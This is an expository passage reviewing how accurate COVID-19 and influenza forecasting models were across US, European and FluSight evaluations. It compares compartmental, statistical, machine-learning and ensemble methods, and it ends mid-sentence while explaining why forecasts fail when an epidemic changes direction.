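Six of the compartmental models show how little a model's basic type determines its accuracy. MechBayes is the SEIR model with a random walk in β described earlier. Dean Karlen, a physicist at the University of Victoria, built Karlen-pypm. IHME-SEIR comes from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation in Seattle, CU-select from Columbia University, DELPHI from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and UCLA-SuEIR from the University of California, Los Angeles.

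| Model | Relative WIS | Relative absolute error of the median | Coverage of 50 percent intervals | Coverage of 95 percent intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MechBayes | 0.63 | 0.67 | 56% | 93% |
| Karlen-pypm | 0.64 | 0.70 | 47% | 86% |
| IHME-SEIR | 0.79 | 0.82 | 25% | 59% |
| CU-select | 0.92 | 0.89 | 43% | 72% |
| DELPHI | 0.99 | 1.01 | 46% | 82% |
| UCLA-SuEIR | 1.37 | 1.21 | 9% | 31% |
| Hub ensemble | 0.61 | 0.66 | 53% | 90% |
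| Persistence baseline | 1.00 | 1.00 | 51% | 88% |

MechBayes and Karlen-pypm were beaten only by the ensemble. Only two of the 28 models, of any kind, did worse than UCLA-SuEIR.

The difference comes partly from the medians and partly from the width of the intervals. If a team's intervals shrink to zero width, its WIS equals the absolute error of its median. For a normally distributed outcome with standard deviation σ, a team with a perfect median and zero-width intervals has an average WIS of σ√(2/π), or about 0.80σ. The same median with the right spread has an average WIS of about σ/√π, or 0.56σ. Omitting the uncertainty therefore makes the average score about 41 percent worse.

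Covid19Sim-Simulator, one of the 28 models, had medians 15 percent closer to the outcomes than the baseline's. But its 95 percent intervals contained only 34 percent of outcomes, which left its overall accuracy slightly worse than the baseline's, with a relative weighted interval score (WIS) of 1.02. UCLA-SuEIR's medians were 21 percent further off than the baseline's, and its intervals missed about 70 percent of outcomes.

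DELPHI's intervals were more reasonable, but its medians were no more accurate than using last week's number as the forecast. IHME-SEIR had good medians but poor intervals. Its relative WIS was still a respectable 0.79 because the WIS penalizes overconfidence fairly lightly. The actual number fell outside IHME-SEIR's 95 percent interval in about two weeks out of five, so DELPHI was the safer model for a planner who needed best and worst cases, even though its relative WIS was worse.

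A model can score badly even when its intervals usually contain the outcome. Epiforecasts-ensemble1 had 87 percent coverage but a relative WIS of 3.17, the worst of any model. Its 50 percent intervals also contained the outcome about half the time, so a few very large misses probably account for the score.

Using extra data did not distinguish the more accurate models from the less accurate ones. Four of the seven individual models with a relative WIS of 0.75 or less used something beyond counts of cases, admissions and deaths, such as mobility or demographic data, as did ten of the 18 models that beat the baseline. Since most of the weaker models had access to the same public sources, how a team used its data must have mattered more than which data it had. The MechBayes team, for example, inspected every forecast by hand before submitting it.

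Assumptions about the future are another possible explanation. In mid-2020, Columbia's model assumed that contact rates would rise by 5 percent a week for two weeks and that the reproduction number would then be 1 (CDC 2020). Under this rule, transmission rises by about 10 percent, and then the number of new infections stays constant, whatever the epidemic was doing before. The rule can add little error to a four-week forecast of deaths, because most people who will die in that time catch the virus before the reproduction number is set to 1. It could add much more error to a forecast of cases.

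*Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) names three models, CU-select, DELPHI and UCLA-SuEIR, that assumed people's behaviour would change during the forecast period. They are the bottom three of the six in the table. MechBayes, at the top, held β at its recent average. Three models are too few to show that assuming a change in behaviour makes forecasts worse, and the teams differed in many other ways. Still, modellers who want to add such an assumption should have to show that it improves forecasts on past dates.

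### A less flattering score for the same forecasts

Colonna and colleagues examined four-week death forecasts from the same hub for 2021 and found that most of the 22 individual models did worse than the baseline, whereas Cramer and colleagues found that most did better.

Much of the disagreement comes from how studies measure accuracy. Colonna and colleagues used the geometric mean of the ratio of reported to forecast deaths. A model that forecasts half the reported deaths one week and double the next has ratios of 2 and 0.5, whose geometric mean is 1, a perfect score. The persistence baseline is too low while a wave rises and too high while it falls, and over a year these errors largely cancel. It beat 17 of the 22 models on this measure, even though its forecasts for single weeks were relatively imprecise. The measure works well for detecting a steady bias, but it is a poor guide to how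 close a forecast for next month will be.

Their results on uncertainty are harder to dismiss. They tested whether outcomes fell in each part of a model's forecast distribution as often as they should, and 16 of the 22 models failed at the usual 5 percent level. The ensemble failed in 12 of 49 states, where a perfectly calibrated forecast would be expected to fail in two or three. The test is too strict for an epidemic because it treats weeks as independent, when misses tend to come in runs. But the coverage figures of Cramer and colleagues support this finding, since 24 of the other 27 models had lower coverage than the baseline at the 95 percent level.

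The two evaluations agree more than their headline results suggest. Most teams' median forecasts were closer to the outcome than last week's number, but most teams' prediction intervals were less reliable than the baseline's. Whether a model with better medians and worse intervals beats the baseline depends on how much weight the score gives to each.

Colonna and colleagues also report that, for a middling model, the weekly ratios of reported to forecast deaths had a geometric standard deviation of about 1.9. If the ratios are roughly bell-shaped on the log scale, a state with a four-week forecast of 100 deaths could expect to report between about 50 and 190 in two weeks out of three.

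### Deaths in 81 countries

The Imperial College group aimed instead to produce one simple weekly forecast for every country with sustained transmission. Bhatia, Parag and colleagues assessed these forecasts for the 39 weeks from 8 March to 29 November 2020 in *Retrospective evaluation of real-time estimates of global COVID-19 transmission trends*. The group combined three models that estimate the reproduction number, mostly from reported deaths, and kept that number at its latest value to forecast one week ahead.

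The four-week forecasts used a rule that could suit other models with a time-varying rate. It averaged weekly estimates of the reproduction number, starting with the latest and going back for as long as the older estimate's 95 percent interval overlapped with the latest estimate's interval. It gave recent weeks more weight and lowered the average as people became immune. The forecast therefore drew on a long history in countries where transmission had been steady for months, but only on the last week or two where transmission had just changed.

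With this method, the 50 percent intervals contained 56.3 percent of outcomes one week ahead and 45.6 percent four weeks ahead. Both figures are close to 50, and Bhatia and colleagues call the model well calibrated. But coverage varied widely. At four weeks its standard deviation was 41 percentage points, so in some countries and weeks nearly every outcome fell inside the interval and in others almost none did. The average is therefore a poor guide to how far to trust the interval for a single country in a single month.

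The errors grew much faster than the coverage fell. The mean relative error was 0.4 at one week, so the simulated forecasts were off by an average of 40 percent of the reported number. At four weeks it was 2.6, with a standard deviation of 28.3. The large standard deviation means that a few forecasts were wrong by huge factors, and Bhatia and colleagues mention forecasts of very large numbers of daily deaths in some countries in early 2020. Small countries also raise the average, because an error of ten deaths is five times the reported number when two people have died. The error was smaller than the reported number in 91 percent of weeks at one week ahead and in 66 percent at four.

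They also compared the one-week forecasts with a no-change forecast, the average of the last ten days. The model had the smaller error in 74 percent of the weeks when deaths were definitely growing and in 77 percent of those when they were definitely falling. The no-change forecast had the smaller error in 69 percent of the weeks when growth was only likely and in 75 percent of those when the trend was unclear.

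The four-week method was less good at forecasting the epidemic's direction. Bhatia and colleagues sorted each week into one of six phases, from definitely growing to definitely decreasing. The phase they forecast matched the phase they assigned afterwards 42 percent of the time one week ahead and 29 percent four weeks ahead. Most of the mismatches were between neighbouring phases or with an uncertain one, and only 15 percent pointed the opposite way. They regard the forecasts as a reliable guide to the overall direction, which seems generous because a forecast of "indeterminate" can't point the opposite way and isn't much help either.

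### Cases in the United States

Forecasts of reported cases did much worse than forecasts of deaths. Lopez and colleagues evaluated 9.7 million case forecasts, made between late July 2020 and December 2021 for the country, the states and more than 3,000 counties. That total counts each county, week and horizon separately.

Only 7 of 22 models beat the baseline for states and territories, while 11 did for the country as a whole. Lopez and colleagues' own counts for the states do not support the statement in their abstract that most case forecasts outperformed the baseline. Six models beat the baseline at both levels. Of the three models that assumed changes in behaviour, CU-select was among those six, but DELPHI and UCLA-SuEIR were not.

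Nearly all the models were overconfident. No model's 50 percent intervals contained more than 36 percent of outcomes at any geographic level, and some models' 95 percent intervals contained as few as 23 percent. Only LNQ-ens1 had 95 percent intervals that contained at least 90 percent of outcomes for the country, the states and the counties. It was a mixture of three machine-learning models whose weights the team set by hand each week. It also had the best scores by most measures, but the team stopped submitting in June 2021, before the Delta wave. Pairwise comparison can adjust its WIS for the missing months but not its coverage, which might well have fallen in the two waves that followed.

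Coverage was worst when cases were rising, which is when it mattered most, and fell below 50 percent during the growth of the winter wave of 2020–21, the Delta wave and the Omicron wave. In November 2020, the hub's ensemble had coverage below 50 percent even one week ahead. In December 2021, as Omicron spread, reported cases fell outside the ensemble's 95 percent interval in most places at every horizon. CDC stopped publishing the case forecasts that month.

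Lopez and colleagues used separate estimates of the reproduction number, R(t), to label every week in every state as increasing, peak, decreasing or nadir (the low point between waves). A week counted as increasing when R(t) was above 1 with 90 percent probability. At peaks and nadirs, most models scored better than the baseline's average over the whole period, but they scored worse while cases were rising or falling. Only LNQ-ens1 and the hub's ensemble scored better than that average in all four phases. The baseline always forecasts a flat line, but it still beat most teams while cases were rising or falling because its intervals were wider.

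Most models were also slow to recognise a change of direction. Lopez and colleagues counted a forecast as predicting a rise if its whole 50 percent interval lay above the latest count, which amounts to at least a 75 percent chance that cases would rise. Such forecasts were most common around peaks, when growth was about to stop. While cases were growing, they were the second most common kind, after forecasts of a stable or uncertain course.

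Some of this is unavoidable, because Lopez and colleagues sorted the weeks by what turned out to happen, and even well-calibrated forecasts look biased when sorted that way. The same caution applies to the waves of deaths described above. But the overconfidence does not depend on the sorting, because coverage was far too low across all weeks combined. Faults in the data don't explain it either, since leaving out weeks with revised counts, or the 3 percent of weeks with outliers, hardly changed the results of their comparison.

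For most models, the advantage over the baseline shrank or vanished in smaller places. LANL-GrowthRate, from Los Alamos National Laboratory, beat the baseline for the country and the states but not in small counties. Random variation in small counts probably explains most of this. If a county expects 20 cases a week, counting noise alone gives a standard deviation of about 4.5, or 22 percent. For a state that expects 20,000 cases, it is less than 1 percent. In the county, noise can hide a rise of 10 percent a week, and a model that finds a trend in the last few counts may be fitting noise. The hub's ensemble was an exception, and its relative WIS was much the same at every scale. Accuracy in small places matters because many decisions, such as how to staff a clinic, depend on what happens in one county.

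### Why deaths were easier to forecast than cases

The US evaluations cover slightly different models and months. The European hub allows a cleaner comparison of the two targets because it collected forecasts of both over the same 52 weeks. Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues (2023), in *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations*, scored 29 models and the hub's ensemble for 32 countries from 8 March 2021 to 7 March 2022, a period that includes Delta and the first months of Omicron.

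The ensemble's typical relative WIS rose from 0.62 one week ahead to 0.90 four weeks ahead for cases, and from 0.69 to 0.76 for deaths. At one week, its improvement on the baseline was at least as large for cases as for deaths, but by four weeks most of its advantage on cases had gone. Its intervals for cases were about right at one week and too narrow after that, while its 95 percent intervals for deaths remained well calibrated throughout.

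Individual models again did less well than the ensemble. For cases and deaths together, a typical model's relative WIS was 1.04, slightly worse than assuming no change, while the ensemble's was 0.71. These figures may slightly overstate accuracy because Sherratt and colleagues left out forecasts made in or just after a week whose count later changed by more than 5 percent. Forecasters working in real time could not skip those weeks.

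The main reason for the difference is that deaths come weeks after infection. MechBayes assumes that people who die spend an average of four days exposed, two days infectious and about 25 more days before death. The table uses these delays to show what share of the deaths and cases on a given day comes from infections that had already happened when the team made its forecast. The calculation assumes that infections have been steady and counts a case when the person becomes infectious.

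| Days after the forecast | Deaths from past infections | Cases from past infections |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 91% | 17% |
| 14 | 73% | 3% |
| 21 | 56% | 0.5% |
| 28 | 42% | 0.1% |

A forecast of deaths two weeks ahead therefore depends mostly on people who are already infected, while a forecast of cases depends almost entirely on future transmission. Reporting delays would somewhat raise the share of cases that comes from people already infected. The share for deaths depends on the assumed delay from infection to death, and with the 19 days that Bhatia and colleagues used, it would drop to about 20 percent at 28 days. The gap between deaths and cases would still be wide.

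Sherratt and colleagues make the same point using the serial interval, the time between the start of symptoms in one person and in the person they infect. For COVID-19 this is typically less than a week, so a four-week case forecast spans at least four rounds of infection. If each infected person infects 10 percent more people than the model assumes, the number of new infections is 10 percent above the forecast after one round and 46 percent above it after four.

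Deaths also make a smoother series than cases. People infected on the same day die over several weeks, so a sharp jump in infections becomes a gradual rise in deaths. Reported cases rise before deaths do, which gives modellers early warning. Of the 28 models of US deaths, 24 used case counts as an input. Lopez and colleagues point out that nothing in ordinary surveillance gives the same early warning of cases. They note that forecasts of hospital admissions in France also did well, and that the French models had local case reports. This suggests that admissions forecasts will get worse wherever testing stops.

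Case counts also depend on testing, which changed several times during these two years, so forecasting cases means predicting both transmission and testing. Countries recorded deaths more consistently than cases and corrected them less.

Some of the advantage may be due to the period studied. Sherratt and colleagues think that the gradual spread of vaccination made trends in deaths change more slowly, which would have helped models that extend the current trend. Stable conditions helped case forecasts too. *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* reports that between January and April 2021, when restrictions were fairly stable, many models beat the baseline up to four weeks ahead for both cases and deaths. Even then, the teams had trouble forecasting the rebound in cases in March, when the Alpha variant took over.

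Sherratt and colleagues advise giving death forecasts more weight than case forecasts when looking more than two weeks ahead. Past accuracy supports this advice. But deaths are easier to forecast largely because they reflect infections from weeks ago, so a health department that waits for the death forecast to rise has already missed the weeks when it could have prevented many of those infections.

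## Compartmental models against statistical models, machine learning and ensembles

Some compartmental models ranked near the top for forecasting COVID-19 deaths in the US and others near the bottom, so modelling transmission does not guarantee a good forecast. It is less clear whether doing so improves short-term forecasts at all. Compartmental models are mechanistic, meaning that they describe how infection spreads. Statistical time series models predict a number from its past values without modelling infection. Machine learning models do much the same with more data and more flexible rules.

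There is reason to expect mechanistic and statistical forecasts to agree over a week or two, because the share of susceptible people, S, usually changes little in that time and most modellers hold the transmission rate, β, near its latest value. Infections then grow or shrink at a constant rate, so their logarithm follows a straight line. A statistical model can produce almost the same line by extending the recent trend in the logarithm of case counts. The forecasts should differ only when something else in the mechanistic model matters, such as a shortage of susceptible people or the delay between infection and death.

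### Tests on the same data

In *A comparison of short-term probabilistic forecasts for the incidence of COVID-19*, Banholzer, Mellan and colleagues (2023) compared two mechanistic models with three statistical ones, using reported cases in six large US states from March 2020 to March 2021. Every Sunday in that year, they fitted each model to the previous two months of data and forecast the next two weeks.

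The mechanistic models, EpiEstim and EpiNow2, use the renewal equation:

E[I(t)] = R(t) × [w(1)I(t−1) + w(2)I(t−2) + …]

Here I(t) is the number of new infections on day t, and w(j) is the share of a person's onward infections that happen j days after that person was infected. When R(t) is 1.1, expected infections today are 10 percent above a weighted average of recent daily infections. The equation is closely related to the SIR model but needs no compartments. EpiNow2 also accounts for reporting delays and for differences between days of the week.

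SARIMA, one of the three statistical models, first subtracts from each day's figure the one a week earlier, then predicts each day from past values and forecast errors. Prophet, an open-source package, fits a trend line that can bend at estimated dates. The third is a Gaussian process, which here combines a slow trend, faster variation and a weekly cycle.

The Gaussian process had the best average CRPS on the logarithm of cases at both horizons and in all six states. Prophet had the worst, and SARIMA, EpiEstim and EpiNow2 had similar scores in between. Two weeks ahead, the Gaussian process's lead over SARIMA and EpiEstim was not statistically significant. Interval quality did not depend on the type of model either. EpiNow2 and the Gaussian process had good coverage, while the intervals of EpiEstim, SARIMA and Prophet were too narrow. EpiEstim's forecasts allow only Poisson noise around the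 expected count, the same weakness as the time-varying SIRD model described earlier.

The Gaussian process did especially well when cases were falling, because it predicted the peak and the decline sooner. A likely reason is that the faster component of such a model returns to its average as the forecast moves further from the data, so recent growth dies out. O'Dea and Drake got a similar improvement in a compartmental model by letting R(t) drift back towards 1. If that is the explanation, the gain came from an assumption about the future that both statistical and compartmental models can include.

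Banholzer and colleagues also measured how well each model predicted hotspots, defined as weekly rises of more than 25 percent. The statistical models did better overall, and Prophet did best, despite having the worst average score. They conclude that knowledge of how the disease spreads did not improve short-term forecasts of cases. However, they used data as revised by January 2022, and for each model they reported the version that scored best over the test year, although the choice of version made little difference. They also tested only forecasts of cases, and forecasts of deaths could gain more from a model of transmission, because most of the people who will die in the next two weeks are already infected.

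Antulov-Fantulin and Böttcher (2022), in *On the accuracy of short-term COVID-19 fatality forecasts*, compared the death forecasts of the US and European COVID-19 hubs' ensembles with those of a much simpler method. Their "Euler forecast", named after a step-by-step method for solving differential equations, starts from the latest weekly count in a smoothed series and adds the latest weekly change for each week ahead. If deaths rose from 1,000 to 1,100 last week, it gives 1,200 for next week and 1,500 for four weeks ahead. The table gives the total absolute error, in deaths, of forecasts one week ahead.

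| Forecasts of weekly deaths | Hub ensemble | Euler forecast | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, June 2020 to June 2021 | 52,885 | 49,925 | 52,660 |
| United States, data to January 2022 | 84,870 | 93,645 | 94,108 |
| Europe, May 2021 to January 2022 | 30,942 | 28,769 | 30,353 |

For forecasts one week ahead, the ensemble's total error was between 9 percent lower and 8 percent higher than that of the Euler forecast, a rule simple enough to apply in a spreadsheet. In Europe, the Euler forecast was closer in only about 36 percent of weeks but had a smaller total error, so the ensemble must have made a few large errors. For forecasts four weeks ahead, the US ensemble's total error up to June 2021 was about 35 percent lower than the Euler forecast's.

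The ensemble looks worse in these results than in those of Cramer and colleagues, who found that it clearly beat the persistence baseline even one week ahead. Antulov-Fantulin and Böttcher scored only the middle estimates and only totals for large areas, whereas Cramer and colleagues scored whole distributions state by state. The Euler forecasts also appear to start from revised counts, which would overstate their accuracy. A health department that wants one number for next week's national deaths can probably use the simple rule. It will need a better method to forecast a single state, a range of outcomes or deaths a month ahead.

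### What the FluSight seasons show

The longest record of different model types competing on the same targets comes from FluSight. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten seasons. From 2014–15 to 2019–20, when teams forecast influenza-like illness (the share of doctor visits for flu symptoms), statistical models generally did better than mechanistic and machine learning models. From 2021–22 to 2024–25, when the target was hospital admissions, no type was consistently better.

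Models of the same type scored differently in the first two of those later seasons. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* labels every entry by type and gives its relative WIS. The table groups the entries by type, leaving out the baseline and FluSight's own ensemble.

| Season and type of model | Number of models | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
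| 2021–22, mechanistic | 3 | 0.83 | 1.02 | 1.70 |
| 2021–22, statistical | 11 | 0.74 | 1.39 | 1.97 |
| 2021–22, one team's own ensemble | 7 | 0.85 | 1.08 | 1.81 |
| 2022–23, mechanistic | 3 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 1.88 |
| 2022–23, statistical | 6 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 1.33 |
| 2022–23, one team's own ensemble | 6 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 1.11 |
| 2022–23, machine learning | 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The mechanistic models had the best median score in both seasons, but with only three models in the group, that means little. Four of the eleven statistical entries in 2021–22 were versions of one team's model, all with scores of 1.30 or worse. The labels are also loose. The mechanistic group for 2021–22 includes a model that was partly statistical, and the evaluation classifies Influpaint, a generative diffusion model of the kind used to produce images, as statistical.

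Scores vary more within each type of model than between types. In 2022–23, the mechanistic model MOBS-GLEAM_FLUH came first with 0.61, while another, JHU_IDD-CovidSP, came last with 1.88. On the log scale, JHU_IDD-CovidSP scored 0.82, better than the baseline. Its forecasts must therefore have been reasonable in most weeks and far too high in a few, the typical failure of a model that extends exponential growth. CMU-TimeSeries, a fairly basic autoregression from Carnegie Mellon University, was the only entry to beat the FluSight ensemble in both seasons.

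Machine learning models had little training data in those years because hospitals had only recently begun to report influenza admissions nationally. At the start of the 2023–24 season, the admissions data covered only one winter with a typical flu epidemic. Ray, Wang and colleagues (2024) therefore added two older series in *Flusion*, which came first that season. One series covers flu hospitalizations at selected hospitals, which they corrected for changes in testing from year to year, and the other estimates the share of doctor visits due to flu.

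Flusion averages the quantiles from three models. Two use gradient boosting, a machine learning method that builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. The third is a Bayesian autoregression that uses admissions data alone. By removing parts of the system, Ray and colleagues found that most of the accuracy came from training a gradient boosting model on several series and all locations at once. Such a model can use what happened in one state's early wave to forecast another state this year. Flusion has no equations for transmission, but its inputs include the time of year and the recent trend, which carry some of the same information.

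Experience may matter more than the type of model. Hines and colleagues found that teams with more years in FluSight tended to forecast better, and the association was statistically significant in four seasons. The same pattern could arise without any team improving if teams that do badly drop out. At least one model, Influpaint, did improve. In 2022–23 it ranked tenth of 17 systems on relative WIS, partly because its forecasts did not join up properly with the latest observed weeks. It ranked twentieth of 27 the next season. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* reports that it was among the top models in 2024–25, after the team had refined its training data and method.

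In 2025–26, CDC received forecasts of hospital admissions from 53 models run by 34 teams, and evaluated the 39 that had submitted at least three quarters of the forecasts. The FluSight ensemble ranked 7th of the 39 and was one of 12 that consistently beat the baseline in every jurisdiction.

Hines and colleagues say the ensemble ranked among the top performers every year. By relative WIS it came second in 2021–22 and fifth in 2022–23, so it was a safe choice in those seasons but not the best one. Its accuracy also varied less by location than any single model's. In 2021–22 its relative WIS ranged from 0.58 to 1.08 across the states, D.C. and Puerto Rico, while individual models' values ranged from 0.46 to 12.58. A state that picks one model by its national score might get a far worse forecast than that score suggests.

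### How Google produced the first-placed model

Shamsi (2026) announced in *Google's AI ranks #1 for predicting flu hospitalizations* that Google's entry came first in CDC's ranking of the 2025–26 admissions forecasts. The charts CDC (2026) published during the season list the entry as Google_SAI-FluEns.

It grew out of Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), a system that combines a large language model with a tree search to write scientific software. The language model writes a program, the system runs it on past data and scores it, and the language model then rewrites the more promising programs. Each rewrite starts a new branch of the tree. ERA can work on any task where a single number measures success, such as the WIS for epidemic forecasts.

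*An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) describes the first test, on COVID-19 hospital admissions in 2024–25. For each forecasting period, the Google team ran a search and selected a model using the preceding six weeks of data. The team also reproduced models that others had submitted to CDC's hub and combined some of them into hybrids. The selected models had an average WIS of 25.9, which was 11 percent below the hub ensemble's 29.1.

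Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, showed that the gain came from hindsight, because the Google team made these forecasts after the season from corrected data, while the hub's teams had only the first reports. The two sets of forecasts scored the same where the latest count was later revised by at most 1 percent, but Google's WIS was 31 percent lower where the revision was more than a quarter. The nine forecasts with the largest revisions, out of 1,430, accounted for a fifth of the whole advantage, and in those nine the ensemble had started from a badly wrong count.

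For 2025–26, the Google team changed its method and submitted forecasts in real time, so the forecasts could not benefit from later data revisions. According to Bracher and Funk, the new version topped the hub leaderboards for all three diseases it covered. It combined several programs, whereas the earlier version had selected one. Combining them probably helped, because six weeks of data give little basis for telling a good program from one that did well by chance.

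A single winter is a short test, and a different model led in each of the earlier seasons described here: CMU-TimeSeries in 2021–22, MOBS-GLEAM_FLUH in 2022–23 and Flusion in 2023–24. But first place for three diseases in the same winter is hard to attribute to luck. That result doesn't show whether forecasters should model transmission, because the search keeps whichever programs score well, with or without equations for infection.

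### Why combining models helps, and when it does not

An average of several forecasts has a guaranteed advantage. Suppose M models forecast f₁ to fₘ admissions, their mean is f̄, and the outcome is y. Then

(f̄ − y)² = average of (fᵢ − y)² − average of (fᵢ − f̄)²

The squared error of the mean forecast equals the models' average squared error minus the variance of their forecasts. If three models forecast 80, 100 and 150 admissions and 120 patients arrive, their squared errors are 1,600, 400 and 900, an average of 967. The variance is 867, and the mean forecast of 110 has a squared error of 100. The mean forecast's squared error is therefore never larger than the models' average, and the improvement grows as the models disagree more. Similarly, when an ensemble averages the models' quantiles, its WIS is never worse than their average WIS.

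Under the formula, the ensemble can still be less accurate than the best model. If 200 patients arrive instead of 120, the mean forecast is off by 90 and the third model by 50. An ensemble is usually more accurate over a season because the best model changes from week to week, and nobody knows in advance which it will be.

Most hubs use the median instead, which lacks this guarantee but is less sensitive to a single absurd forecast. If two models forecast 100 admissions and the third forecasts 2,000 because of a data error, the median is 100 and the mean is 733. But the median can be less accurate than the mean when the outlier is right. If the third model forecasts 200 and 200 patients arrive, the median is off by 100 and the mean by 67. The first forecast of a surge therefore tends to have little effect on a median ensemble.

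The benefit also shrinks when models make the same mistakes. If each of M unbiased models has an error with standard deviation σ, and any two errors have correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the average forecast's error is

σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M)

If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.3, averaging five models reduces the typical error by 34 percent, and averaging twenty reduces it by 42 percent. With a correlation of 0.8, averaging five reduces it by 8 percent, twenty by 10 percent, and any larger number by less than 11 percent. Forecasts of the same epidemic are likely to have a correlation closer to 0.8, since most forecasters start from the same surveillance reports and extend the same recent trend. If a holiday delays reporting or schools close unexpectedly, most of their forecasts will be wrong in the same direction.

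The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control launched the RespiCast hub in 2023 to forecast influenza-like illness and acute respiratory infections in 26 countries. *Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators* (2026) evaluates the hub's forecasts one to four weeks ahead over its first two winters. The ensemble beat both the persistence baseline and the individual models in most countries and weeks, though its intervals were somewhat too narrow. It did relatively worse in certain weeks, probably partly because fewer teams participated.

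In 2024–25, a German hub combined eight models to forecast doctor visits for acute respiratory infections and hospital admissions for severe ones. *Multi-model forecasting of respiratory disease activity in Germany during the 2024–2025 season* (Schienle, 2026) reports that the ensemble was among the best forecasts but, unlike ensembles in earlier projects of this kind, did not consistently beat individual models. Many of the models predicted curves that were too flat and turned down too early, and averaging cannot remove an error that most of the models share.

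CDC still uses the unweighted median for FluSight. Giving better models more weight might improve the forecasts, but the two seasons in the table show why weights are hard to set. MOBS-GLEAM_FLUH was slightly worse than the baseline in 2021–22 and ranked first a year later, so weights based on the first season would have given it little influence in the second.

A model's own score is also a poor guide to how much it improves an ensemble. Suppose two unbiased forecasts have errors with standard deviations of 10 and 15 admissions. If the errors are independent, the best weighted average puts 31 percent of the weight on the worse forecast and reduces the standard deviation to 8.3. If their correlation is 10/15, about 0.67, or higher, the best average gives the worse forecast no positive weight. *Beyond forecast leaderboards* (2024) measures a model's importance by its contribution to the ensemble's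 accuracy. *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England* built ensembles from subsets of the UK Health Security Agency's models to estimate how much each one changed the score. An organiser who already has ten similar autoregressions may gain more from adding one mediocre compartmental model than an eleventh good autoregression.

Prediction markets added little or nothing to the FluSight ensemble's flu forecasts in a 2026 test. On sites such as Polymarket, people bet on future events, and the price of a bet implies a probability. Traders can react to news at once and lose money if they are wrong, so prices might contain information that the models lack. *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* (Dudley and Magdaleno, 2026) tested 16 weekly markets on the cumulative US rate of flu hospitalization between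 January and May 2026. The markets scored at about the 17th percentile of FluSight's models. Dudley and Magdaleno also mixed market prices with the FluSight ensemble in every proportion. On both the Brier score and the logarithmic score, the best mix gave the market zero weight. On the CRPS, the best mix gave it 18 percent, for a gain of less than 1 percent.

They chose the market's weight on the same 16 events they scored, which could only exaggerate the market's value, yet the weight was still zero on two of the three scores. They also scored market prices over each market's whole life, including late prices that reflected newer data than the FluSight forecasts had. But that average also includes early prices, so they may overstate how much the comparison favours the markets.

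Part of the problem was that few people were trading. A typical week's market attracted $15,000 to $25,000 in bets, compared with about $3.7 billion for the 2024 US presidential election. In the first market, traders assigned nearly 8 percent probability to values below the total already reported, which is impossible for a cumulative count. Markets with more money and better-informed traders might do better, but Dudley and Magdaleno doubt that public health agencies should encourage people to bet on illness. The evidence covers only sixteen weeks of one season on one platform, so market prices might still contribute in future, but agencies have no reason to add them now.

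### What a model of transmission still offers

The clearest advantage of a mechanistic model is that it can account for an epidemic slowing as fewer people remain susceptible. Suppose a flu strain has a basic reproduction number, R₀, of 1.6 and 70 percent of the population is susceptible, so R(t) is 1.12. With a recovery rate of 0.25 per day, infections grow by about 23 percent a week. If 5 percent of the population catches flu over the next four weeks, the susceptible share falls to 65 percent, R(t) falls to 1.04, and growth slows to about 7 percent a week.

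Extending the trend would give 2.3 times as many infections after four weeks. Allowing for the steady fall in susceptible people gives about 1.75 times as many, so the trend forecast is about a third too high. After one week the two forecasts differ by only 2 percent. This helps explain why mechanistic models improve so little on trend forecasts in tests one or two weeks ahead, and it suggests they should improve most at three or four weeks in a large wave.

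That gain depends on knowing how many people are immune, which case reports alone rarely show. If only half the population had been susceptible at the start, with the same R(t) of 1.12, infection of the same 5 percent of the population would bring R(t) down to about 1.01 and growth would almost stop. An antibody survey can narrow the estimate of immunity. Without one, the mechanistic forecast may be no better than the trend, and it will look more precise than it is if the modeller enters immunity as a single number.

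A mechanistic model can also represent events that have never happened. In the example above, vaccinating another 5 percent of the population would lower R(t) from 1.12 to 1.04 if everyone vaccinated was susceptible beforehand and fully protected afterward. A time series model fitted to past admissions has no term for a new vaccination campaign or a new variant. Banholzer and colleagues consider mechanistic models important for such questions, even though they found no advantage in short-term accuracy.

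New diseases are another case, because Flusion needed years of older flu data and a new virus has none. A compartmental model's equations give the general shape of a wave from the first weeks, although the modeller still has to guess the rates. Data from other diseases may partly make up for the missing history, but training on influenza helps less the more a new virus differs from it in its delays and in how much immunity people already have.

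Finally, the rates in a mechanistic model have a meaning outside the forecast. If R(t) is 1.3, for example, transmission must fall by about a quarter for the epidemic to stop growing. An autoregression does not give this figure directly. However, a mechanistic model can forecast well even if its rates are wrong. A health department that only wants to know how many beds it will need in two weeks can choose any type of model, preferably an ensemble, by its past accuracy on that department's own target. To judge whether a planned measure will be enough, the department needs a mechanistic model and independent evidence for the rates.

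## Why forecasts fail when an epidemic changes direction

Most forecasting models, mechanistic or statistical, extend the recent trend in some form, so their worst errors tend to come when the trend ends. In the US COVID-19 hub, for example, prediction intervals for cases missed the observed counts most often while each wave was growing. Better fitting cannot remove these errors, because the data reflect past values of the transmission rate, β, and a forecast depends on its future values.

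### How a change in transmission reaches the forecast

Suppose again that an epidemic has 1,000 infectious people, a recovery rate γ of 0.2 per day and a β of 0.26 per day, so infections grow by 0.06 per day. On day 0, a forecaster estimates both rates perfectly and assumes that β will stay constant. On day 7, people start to avoid contact and β drops to 0.18, so infections then shrink at a rate of 0.02 per day.

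| Day | Infectious people | Forecast made on day 0 | Forecast divided by outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1,520 | 1,520 | 1.0 |
| 14 | 1,320 | 2,320 | 1.8 |
| 21 | 1,150 | 3,530 | 3.1 |
| 28 | 1,000 | 5,370 | 5.4 |

The one-week forecast is exactly right and the four-week forecast is more than five times too high, although the forecaster's estimate of β was correct on the day. The size of the miss follows a simple rule:

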